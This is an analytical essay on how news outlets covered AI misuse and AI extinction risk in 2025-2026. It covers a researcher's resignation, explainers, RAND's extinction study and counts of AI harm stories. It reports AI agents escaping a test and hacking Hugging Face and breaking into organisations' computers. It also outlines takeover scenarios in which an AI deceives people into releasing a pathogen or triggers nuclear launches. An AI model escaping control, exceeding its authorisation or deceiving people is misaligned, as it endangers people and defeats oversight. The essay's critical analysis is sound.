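Nobody in these cases built a weapon, and two of the five mainly involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. Volz nevertheless introduced biological misuse as an "existential risk of AI" that had received less attention than others. Fox Business' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, was cautious, but the article appeared with a video about a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

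In its summary of the magazine's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026), the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review described AI-designed biological weapons as one of the ways AI leaders warn that humanity could end. As support, it cited the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, which was about chemical weapons, and the requests that Anthropic had reported. But it added that quite a few scientists think present safeguards are sufficient.

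Even an attack with the most frightening disease in Anthropic's cases would fall far short of extinction. Bird flu kills about half of the people with confirmed infections, and it does not yet spread efficiently between people. If someone made a version that spread efficiently, and it infected everyone on Earth and killed at the same rate, it would kill billions of people but leave billions alive. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors are less likely to confirm mild infections.

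Defenders of the extinction claim can reply that an engineered disease may not have the same limits as a natural one, and that the collapse of farming and medicine could kill many people the disease did not. The chatbot transcripts cannot settle these arguments about biology and society, which RAND has examined in a separate study of extinction.

Anyone trying to cause extinction would face much harder problems than Active Site's beginners did. For this reason, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI's help to experts matters more for existential risk than its help to novices. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who study such risks. Its argument seems right, although novices could still kill many people with a less dangerous weapon.

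## September 2026: how the press explained the way AI could kill everyone

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, had said Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

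Many readers already had reason to worry. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that its systems broke into computers at three organisations.

The resignation reached far more people than a research paper would. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reported over 110 million views on X, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million. The summary of an Associated Press (AP) report that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) counted views as people, saying that 100 million had seen the posts. One person can account for several views, so the audience on X was probably smaller, although many others must have seen the story in the news.

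Both men were worried about AI itself. Coxon asked fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and the plan Hubinger said was missing was for alignment. Neither blamed terrorists or hostile governments in the posts that newspapers quoted. Coxon mentioned China, but only to warn that companies were using fear of it to justify moving faster.

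### What changed in the first reports

Coxon's "end of the decade" was a little over three years away, while Hubinger's ten years ran to 2036. A CNN reporter's explainer, which Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, opened with the claim that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which could mean either deadline. The explainer then gave Hubinger's figure with its correct ten-year period, but a reader who stopped at the opening might well have thought the 10 per cent applied to 2030.

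Fortune reported in its headline that Coxon quit in alarm at what he saw in three years at "the lab". According to Mint, he spent those three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, only four months of them at Anthropic. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what competition would lead companies to do later, which is a weaker charge than the headline implied.

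Percentages caused more confusion. AI researchers talk about "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes a disaster, but they disagree on which disasters count. Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, but it still listed their estimates together. Geoffrey Hinton's was 10 to 20 per cent, Dario Amodei's was 10 to 25 per cent for a "catastrophic outcome", and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's was 99.99 per cent. Amodei's range could include outcomes that most people survive. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

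The same thing happened with a remark by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board. He expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and said that "most people could die" if they did. Axios quoted him in its article about the extinction debate, although his wording allowed for survivors.

### Six explainers

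Axios published its explainer the day after the resignation. Agence France-Presse (AFP) followed that week with an article that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo carried as *Doomsday tech*. CNN published its explainer on 17 September, and Singapore's Straits Times ran Lee's *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (2026) on 20 September. ABC News carried AP's explainer on 23 September as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). At the end of the month, the American magazine The Nation published Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026).

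| Explainer | How AI might kill people | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Biological or chemical weapons; attacks on infrastructure; concentrated power; AI that improves itself | Bad actors or a rogue AI |
| Prothom Alo, from AFP | New diseases that robots spread; nuclear war; removal of oxygen from the air | The machine, though people are the greater risk for now |
| Scripps News, from CNN | Engineered plague; robots; nuclear weapons; a planet rebuilt for computers | The machine, perhaps with the help of people it has tricked |
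| Lee, Straits Times | Bioterrorism; cyberattacks; disinformation; AI weapons | Mostly people |
| ABC News, from AP | Nuclear war; biological weapons; a machine with the wrong goal; a takeover of the internet | Mostly people for the weapons, the machine for the rest |
| Klare, The Nation | AI that pursues its own interests | The machine |

Biological weapons appear in five of the six accounts, but the accounts differ on who would be responsible. In Lee's version, a terrorist uses a chatbot. Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, told AFP that an AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens if it decided that humans were in its way. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, told CNN that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making and releasing the virus.

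Axios separated "humans weaponizing" AI from "humans losing control of it", which is close to the distinction between misuse and rogue AI. But it also wrote that a rogue AI could develop biological or chemical weapons "for nefarious actors". An AI that had escaped human control would have no obvious reason to supply criminals, so the writer probably merged the two paths while summarising them.

The Straits Times has the clearest mismatch between headline and article. The danger in the headline is "runaway AI agents", but Lee calls bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, mass disinformation and advanced weaponry the "four existential threats", and her examples mostly involve people getting AI to do what they wanted. A hacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against nine Mexican government agencies and obtained some 400 million records. A Chinese-speaking group directed swarms of agents at about 50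 organisations. Developers in Russia used Claude to write software for attack drones. The agents in these cases worked with little supervision, which may be why an editor chose "runaway", but they did the tasks their users had set. Lee comes closest to a runaway machine in describing the fear that autonomous weapons will choose whom to kill.

None of Lee's examples comes close to extinction either. Stealing tax and vehicle records is serious, but it does not directly kill anyone. Lee also wrote that agents can learn to hunt down rogue agents, citing an OpenAI model that finds flaws in software. Such a model would help defenders against any hacker, human or AI, but it does not catch rogue agents.

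Klare wrote that a superintelligence would have "its own aspirations and preferences" and owe no loyalty to its creators, and he cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. The break-in is good evidence that developers can lose track of what their agents are doing, but weaker evidence that AI has aspirations. OpenAI was testing the models on cyberattacks when they attacked a target that nobody had authorised, and a badly specified task could lead models to do that even if they had no preferences of their own.

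The remedies each article covered matched the dangers it described. Klare described the Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to disable a system quickly if it behaved recklessly. Axios, which covered both reckless AI and its misuse by people, mentioned kill switches and a RAND Corporation list of nine measures for keeping bad actors from making biological weapons with AI.

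### One article under two headlines

AP's headline described "doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk". The Los Angeles Times ran the same article as *How AI could put humanity at risk*, followed by "Nuclear war, bioweapons and a runaway internet". Its headline dropped the attribution to researchers. Neither headline mentioned the scenario of a machine with the wrong goal, which has its own section in the article and is closest to what Coxon and Hubinger had warned about.

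In that section AP's reporters explained the "paper clip maximizer", a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible might turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories, without any ill will towards people. They noted that the last scenario, a takeover of the internet by a swarm of agents, might not end humanity. The Los Angeles Times headline therefore named a danger that its own article described as survivable and left out a deadlier one.

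AP also wrote that "for many AI researchers" the danger is that people, nations or groups will use AI to wipe out their adversaries, rather than that AI agents will decide to end humanity. The article names no researcher who holds this view, and the two whose posts had set off the debate did not hold it. A government that wiped out its adversaries would presumably want its own side to survive, so AP replaced a warning about the end of humanity with one about a terrible war.

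### Why the question "how" leads to misuse

AP reported that Coxon wanted to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, and had found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Some people who share his fears think it is a mistake to ask for specific scenarios. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, told CNN that the worry was an AI that could start from almost nothing and build its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced, not one that takes ours. Russell said that if we could ask chimpanzees how humans might wipe them out, they probably couldn't give all the right answers.

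The argument is somewhat convincing. A beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner knows this because champions have beaten beginners many times, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. The chimpanzee comparison also assumes an equally large gap in ability, which is one of the points the critics dispute.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told CNN that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, called appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He accepted them in casual conversation but wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone made law. This standard is reasonable for most regulation but works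 less well for a danger that might arrive only once, because the evidence could be complete too late to use.

Reporters have far more real events to describe when they write about misuse than about rogue AI. Lee could cite stolen records, closed accounts and Anthropic's own misuse report, and she could retell David Relman's encounter with a chatbot that planned an attack on a transport system. These stories have victims, dates and named experts. The Hugging Face break-in was the best equivalent for rogue AI, but getting from a hacked website to human extinction takes several further steps that no one has seen happen.

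Timing also leads writers to focus on misuse. Russell told AFP that fears of extinction do not concern current systems, and that "in the next year or two" human misuse was the higher risk, giving an AI-enabled terror attack as an example. Axios cited the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. A journalist who asks what AI could do soon will hear about misuse even from people who are more worried about the machines themselves in the long run.

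But Russell was comparing different harms. He did not say that a terrorist could cause human extinction by 2028. Readers can easily think he did when an explainer starts with extinction and then reports his short-term judgement, though AFP separated that judgement from the machine scenarios with the words "in the meantime".

Even writers who tried to explain how AI could kill everyone had to draw on familiar disasters. CNN's reporter went through plague, robots and nuclear weapons, and questioned each. The reporter pointed out that Elon Musk had repeatedly failed to bring his Optimus robots to market on schedule, while experts raised the doubts about plague and nuclear weapons. Xing compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, because every piece has to go in at the right time and temperature. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already public, and that laws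 and supply controls keep the weapons rare. Khlaaf said that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive.

Stuxnet shows that an attacker cannot log in from a distance, but also that a person carrying a USB drive can get past the barrier. This matters because Larsen's scenario depends on an AI that is good at persuading people. Russell suggested that an AI might cause a nuclear launch without controlling the weapons, by hacking early-warning systems so that people launched the missiles themselves.

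### What RAND found

CNN's reporter wrote that nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life. RAND had examined that assumption in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, and disagreed with it. The study's lead author, physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work for a wider audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

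Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They took extinction literally, so the collapse of society did not count. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They analysed three routes, nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet, and did not estimate a probability for any of them.

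The researchers judged that safeguards in command systems currently prevent an AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if armed forces gave AI a part in the decision. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer wrote, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would put less soot into the air than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

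Disease was a more plausible route. But by Vermeer's arithmetic, a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone infected. However, some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them by other means, after most of the people who kept the world's power stations and factories running had died.

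The third and least familiar route was extreme global warming. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. An AI would have to organise their production without anyone noticing or stopping it.

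The team concluded that to succeed by any of these routes, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running once there were no people to maintain it. None of the three routes could succeed by accident. But Vermeer thought people might create an AI with all four abilities, deliberately or not.

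### How the press used it

*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), from the technology news site The Sociable, covered all three routes and quoted the study's description of the heating scenario as "a true extinction threat". But it called the work "wargames" and "simulations". In a war game, players take turns making decisions, and a simulation runs a model to see what happens. RAND's researchers instead reasoned through written scenarios with some calculation. This is a sensible method, but it gives readers less reason to think anyone had tested the result.

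ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* described nuclear war and climate change as unlikely routes to human extinction and pandemics as the bigger threat. This fairly reflects what Vermeer's team wrote about ordinary climate change, but it omits deliberate heating of the planet, which they took very seriously. In 2026, AP cited the study's findings on nuclear weapons and disease but not the heating scenario. It also reported RAND's view on whether AI could cause a nuclear launch, but not the finding more relevant to an article about doomsday, that using every warhead would probably leave survivors.

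AP conveyed that humans, not an autonomous AI, oversaw and carried out the attack in the study's disease scenario, which supported AP's emphasis on bad actors. Someone who read only Vermeer's article would instead picture a hypothetical AI with its own aim and the ability to hide it. The study does not settle who is to blame, since either a person or a flaw in training might give the AI that aim.

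References to "RAND" can mislead because it has published on both sides of whether the skill needed to build a weapon limits the danger from chatbots. Lee cited an unnamed RAND report from 2025 for the reassuring point that turning a chatbot's advice into a weapon still takes expertise and laboratory skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, that safety assessments which rely on this point may create a false sense of security. They gave the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a bomb, though the comparison is limited because a bomb is much easier to make than a virus.

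### Was RAND asking the right question?

The sharpest reply to the study came a month later from Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argued that the hard part is taking control. An AI that already ruled humanity could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. The AI would not have to hurry either, since people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

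The Observatory's point about the last stage weakens RAND's argument that isolated survivors would be a serious obstacle. But the Observatory assumes that the AI has already won. To get that far, the AI would still need to control physical systems and persuade or deceive a great many people, which are two of Vermeer's four requirements. The Observatory has mainly moved the difficulty to an earlier stage, and RAND did not try to estimate how likely a takeover was.

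Soares disputes another of the four requirements. He told CNN that an AI would not need to aim at extinction, because machines with almost any goal that more computers would help them reach might remake the planet in a way people could not survive. If he is right, humanity could die as a side effect, as ants do when construction workers destroy their hill. Vermeer's team considered existing weapons and chemicals, and killing everyone with those takes sustained effort. Soares has in mind a machine able to rebuild the surface of the Earth. The RAND study is therefore reassuring about the near future, but much less so about the superintelligence that Coxon and Hubinger feared.

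### Does doom sell?

Many people thought the warnings served Anthropic's interests. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that people saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing. As in 2023, sceptics suspected a sales pitch, and AFP reported their view that scary warnings make AI look worth investing in. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told AP that the arguments were "sci-fi" and tempting for the laboratories because they help with recruitment.

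Warnings about AI drew objections from both the right and the left. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" and compared it with warnings about climate change. The Nation's article also quoted the left-wing writer Richard Seymour, who argued that treating machines as if they had wills of their own hides the human purposes behind them.

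Business Today, an Indian magazine, reported MIT Technology Review's reply that companies do have an incentive to portray AI as world-changing, but that warning their own products could cause a catastrophe is not an obvious way to sell them. Axios made a similar point by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

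Neither side can win this argument in general, because a warning may put off customers while attracting investors and ambitious engineers, so the details of particular warnings are more informative. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his shares in the company vested, which would have taken six months, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often tone down their fears for the press, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

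Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so his motives are open to suspicion in a way that Coxon's are not. But he said publicly that the company had no plan for its most important safety problem, which would be an odd way to promote it before a share sale. A warning about misuse would be much better marketing. When Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to misuse Claude, it presented its product as powerful and itself as responsible. If the companies were choosing which dangers to warn about for commercial reasons, they would probably talk mostly about bad actors.

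Guerrero-Saade's point about recruitment is more convincing than the one about shares. Some talented people will want to work on something they believe could decide humanity's future, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the company that takes the danger seriously. That could lead staff to exaggerate the danger to themselves without meaning to deceive anyone. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who has worked on nuclear risks, described something similar to CNN. He thought programmers find it "very seductive" to see a machine spring to life, and that this leads them to expect limitless progress.

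Others accepted the companies' warnings and blamed them for building AI anyway, as in the Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. According to AFP, Anthropic answered that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Coxon called that reasoning a "hubristic gamble" and wanted the companies to coordinate, perhaps through a temporary ban on making their models more capable.

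### Into October

By late September some writers had lost patience with talk of extinction. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. In October The Nation, which only days or weeks earlier had published Klare's article about the danger of AI that disobeys, turned to the danger of AI that does exactly what its controllers want. Its main example was Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham.

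The version in which AI itself attacks humanity was meanwhile spreading abroad. *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), published by the Hungarian site Origo, listed six "terrifying" ways a superintelligence could destroy humanity, including disease, power cuts, interrupted food and water supplies, and fake news that stirs up conflict. Several of these had appeared in 2023 as things people might do with AI. Origo attributed them to a superintelligence, which it compared with Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. It also introduced Coxon as an AI safety expert, though he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which developers first train a model on huge quantities of text.

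Two columnists asked a chatbot how AI could cause human extinction. One, in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, had grown up expecting nuclear war and doubted the new warnings. The chatbot described a superintelligence with badly chosen goals, which he found uncomfortably plausible. The other, Cribb (2026), published ChatGPT's list on 20 October in *How AI thinks it might end humans*. The list put loss of control first and biological threats second.

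Cribb's title makes this sound like inside information. A chatbot composes its answers from patterns in what people have written, so the answers the two columnists got probably repeated the arguments of researchers such as Bostrom and Russell. ChatGPT began with the loss of control, as Coxon and Hubinger had. Under biological threats, it listed "a malicious person, group, or poorly controlled automated system" as possible culprits.

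## How much news coverage is about misuse or extinction

Reporters covered the nerve agent experiment, the extinction statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation because somebody had raised an alarm. Collecting such stories cannot show whether they are typical of AI news. To find that out, researchers have to gather AI articles on all subjects and count how many mention each danger. The few who have done this found that extinction takes up a small part of the news and misuse a much larger part, though most of the misuse coverage is about deception rather than weapons.

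### News from 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, made the broadest count. They used GDELT, a database that monitors online news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, ranging from "artificial intelligence" to "driverless car" and "virtual reality". They kept only national news outlets and excluded any that a ratings website had classed as satire, conspiracy or otherwise unsuitable. Their software could read only about a quarter of these articles, because many of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. This left 42,853 articles, 43 per cent of them from the United States.

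The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out the articles that described harms from AI and summarise each harm in a sentence. It listed 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand to work out a set of categories, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article can count towards several categories:

| Category | Share of the articles that reported a harm | Misuse it includes |
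|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Deception, election interference, repression by governments |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Cybercrime |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% | None |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Extremism, weapons development, child abuse material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Not separated from other causes |
| Environmental | 1.9% | None |

Existential risk came fifth of six categories, but the researchers had dropped six others because GPT-4o too often failed to recognise harms that belonged in them. In a count of individual harms across all twelve, existential risk came ninth. The percentages also exclude articles that reported no harm. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, a little under 3 per cent of all 42,853. Even that figure overstates the coverage of extinction, because the category includes the collapse of civilisation, which some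 people would survive.

Misuse has no row of its own because the categories mostly describe the kind of harm, not who causes it. A dictator's surveillance of his people is classed as societal risk, along with job losses, while a terrorist asking a chatbot about biological weapons is classed as content safety, along with hate speech and pornography. GPT-4o also had to give each harm a single label, so a story about a terrorist who wipes out humanity with a virus could have gone under either content safety or existential risk. The figures therefore cannot show how many of the extinction stories blamed a bad actor.

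The 1,060 summaries that the researchers sorted by hand give a better idea of the proportions. They put 38 under existential risk and a total of 38 under repression by governments, online crime, and violence and extremism (which includes weapons). They put 137 under deception and political manipulation. So when journalists wrote about people misusing AI, they were usually writing about fake images, scams and election lies, which are not expected to cause human extinction.

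GPT-4o's mistakes probably inflate the existential figure. It correctly labelled nearly all of the 38 harms that the researchers called existential, but gave the same label to about a dozen others. Across all categories, the researchers judged about 15 per cent of its choices to be plainly wrong. The instructions in the paper's appendix also define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody copied the definition from the ethics category. If GPT-4o received that definition, it must have relied on the category's name instead.

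### Six countries, and left against right

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) is a second count by the same researchers, covering news from six countries. It used the same database, the same months and almost the same search terms, so it is not an independent check on the first. Its advantage is a different classification, which has "malicious actors & misuse" as one of seven categories. The classification comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. GPT-4o also did better with this classification, agreeing closely with the researchers on a test sample of 300 harms.

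| Country | Articles that reported a harm | Malicious actors and misuse | AI safety failures, including extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 31% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 38% | 19% |
| India | 1,255 | 35% | 15% |
| Australia | 561 | 39% | 14% |
| Israel | 266 | 35% | 21% |
| South Africa | 206 | 33% | 18% |

Misuse was the largest category in four of the countries, and in the United States and South Africa it came second to social, economic and environmental harm. A third of the articles mention misuse, but the category ranges from weapons of mass destruction to propaganda, fraud and plagiarism. An article about a student who has a chatbot write an essay counts the same as one about someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack. Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the seven categories, so readers can't tell how many articles were about weapons.

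The column for safety failures is just as mixed. It includes extinction, chatbots that make mistakes, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. It also includes some misuse, because one subdivision covers AI with dangerous abilities, whether the harm comes from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". A story about a chatbot that could help design a virus might fit either column, but GPT-4o had to choose one.

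The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-biased outlets mentioned misuse in 43.1 per cent of their articles about harms, and left-biased outlets in 36.2 per cent, both more than the outlets in between. Right-biased outlets accused the government of misusing AI to "make AI woke" or to replace conservative thought on the internet with "leftist narratives". Left-biased outlets worried about AI that would "push far-right agenda on social media" or help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud. The researchers found very few articles in left-biased outlets about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

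The figure for right-biased outlets comes from only about 460 articles, more than half of them from two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters, so it reflects a few partisan sites more than conservative news in general. Right-biased outlets also mentioned existential risk more often in the 27-country count, in 9.1 per cent of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-biased outlets. In the American articles about safety failures, right-biased outlets wrote about AI "annihilat[ing] humankind", while left-biased outlets wrote about chatbots that lacked a "real moral compass" and had safeguards that were easy to break.

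### Panic or hype

These low figures for extinction contradict the common complaint that the press covers it too much. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media in 2023, citing examples such as a Time magazine cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a headline about evil robots rising up like the Terminator. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she complained that The New York Times and other prestigious outlets had adopted the tabloids' scaremongering. In her later review of the year, Techdirt's *2024*, she blamed an "influence operation" funded by wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Ethicists led by Nancy Jecker of the University of Washington also criticised reporters who invite doomsayers to speak, according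 to UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He reviewed research on AI news and found that industry mostly led the coverage, which was generally positive and often took companies' claims at face value. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found few critical voices in Canada's established media. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

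Much of the disagreement comes from which articles each side looked at. Weiss-Blatt chose covers and headlines because they were alarming. The studies Nielsen relied on covered AI news in general, including many product launches. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova's dissertation at the London School of Economics, uses British articles from significant moments in the debate about AI and existential risk. That is a sensible way to find out whose voices dominate the debate, but it cannot show how common articles about existential risk are, because the sample contains only those articles.

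Both sides can also be right about the same news. About 1,180 articles in the 27-country count mentioned existential risk, which is more than one a day over almost three years, and the software could read only a quarter of the articles. Someone who followed the subject closely could read about existential risk every day and reasonably feel flooded, although these articles were under 3 per cent of the total. Allaham and colleagues also give a single average for the whole period, so a rush of stories in June 2023 followed by months of silence would look the same as steady coverage. They count a front-page article the same as one deep inside a business section, so they did not measure prominence, which is part of Weiss-Blatt's complaint.

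Nielsen's evidence is weaker for recent years. He acknowledged that most of the studies predated the chatbot boom, and that early work on British headlines about chatbots had found warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers" alongside the promises, which he thought was perhaps closer to what Weiss-Blatt had described. His account fits AI news as a whole up to 2024 better than hers, but hers may well describe coverage in the days after a major warning.

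Hype and panic can also appear in the same article. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a report that repeated it uncritically was both alarming and led by industry. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* makes this case in its title. Bode (2026) applied the argument to September's coverage in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writing that the technology industry had persuaded the press to "hyperventilate over hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". He also accused the press of telling people that software had become aware and was about to kill everybody. That is unfair to the CNN and AP explainers, which both quoted sceptics.

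João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less cheerleading for AI than critics claim. Journalists tended to present AI as unavoidable but its outcome as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers. Some may have come from people the journalists quoted, since the extinction statement itself mentions nuclear war.

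Magalhães still blames the newspapers. He argues that they served large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. The same criticism could apply to coverage of extinction warnings, because readers who believe that somebody will build a dangerous machine whatever they do have little reason to ask for a pause. But three large newspapers are a narrow basis for a conclusion about the press, and the university gives no percentages.

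### What the counts miss

These researchers worked mainly with news from democracies, much of it in English. The 27-country sample has only 549 articles from China, about 1 per cent of the total. Because they are in English, they were probably meant largely for foreigners, so they cannot show how often Chinese state media tell people at home about the dangers of AI. Nielsen cites a comparison of Britain, China and India in which AI coverage reflected each country's priorities, hopes and fears. *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества* ("Huge teams with gigantic budgets are working on the destruction of humanity"), a September 2026 press review in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that China saw the new warnings as another round of the Cold War. One sentence in a foreign newspaper is weak evidence, but it suggests that a warning about AI can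 reach Chinese readers as a story about American hostility.

No published count appears to cover September 2026 either. The two counts by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024, long before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but its data also stop in 2024. It maps how people make sense of AI and doesn't measure how often the news mentions each danger. One of the main debates it identifies is whether AI is a passive tool or something with a mind, which resembles the choice between blaming the misuser and blaming the machine.

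Nobody has yet measured extinction's share of AI news that month, so the best description of the coverage is still an impression. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), claimed there was "scarcely a single news website or cable show" that had not run the doom story. That may be true, given how widely Coxon's posts spread. If it is, extinction's share was probably far larger than the 3 per cent of earlier years, though it could have fallen again within weeks.

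The commentary itself would be hard for GPT-4o to classify. The writer blames developers who encouraged their systems' behaviour and then stopped watching them, which is neither misuse nor, in the writer's view, rogue AI. But the headline's warning about "the humans behind" the bots sounds like a warning about bad actors.

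## Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The BBC printed this objection in 2023, and the journal *Nature* published an editorial that year headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, points out that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

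The worry is older than the extinction statement. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, includes an academic who said that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had told "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The academic said these stories made superintelligence easy to talk about, but did not make it the greatest risk.

The argument, now known as the distraction hypothesis, has four steps:

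1. People have limited attention, so giving more of it to one danger leaves less for others.
2. Stories about extinction are dramatic enough to take a large share.
3. That share comes from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and job losses.
4. Concern about those harms therefore falls, and governments do less about them.

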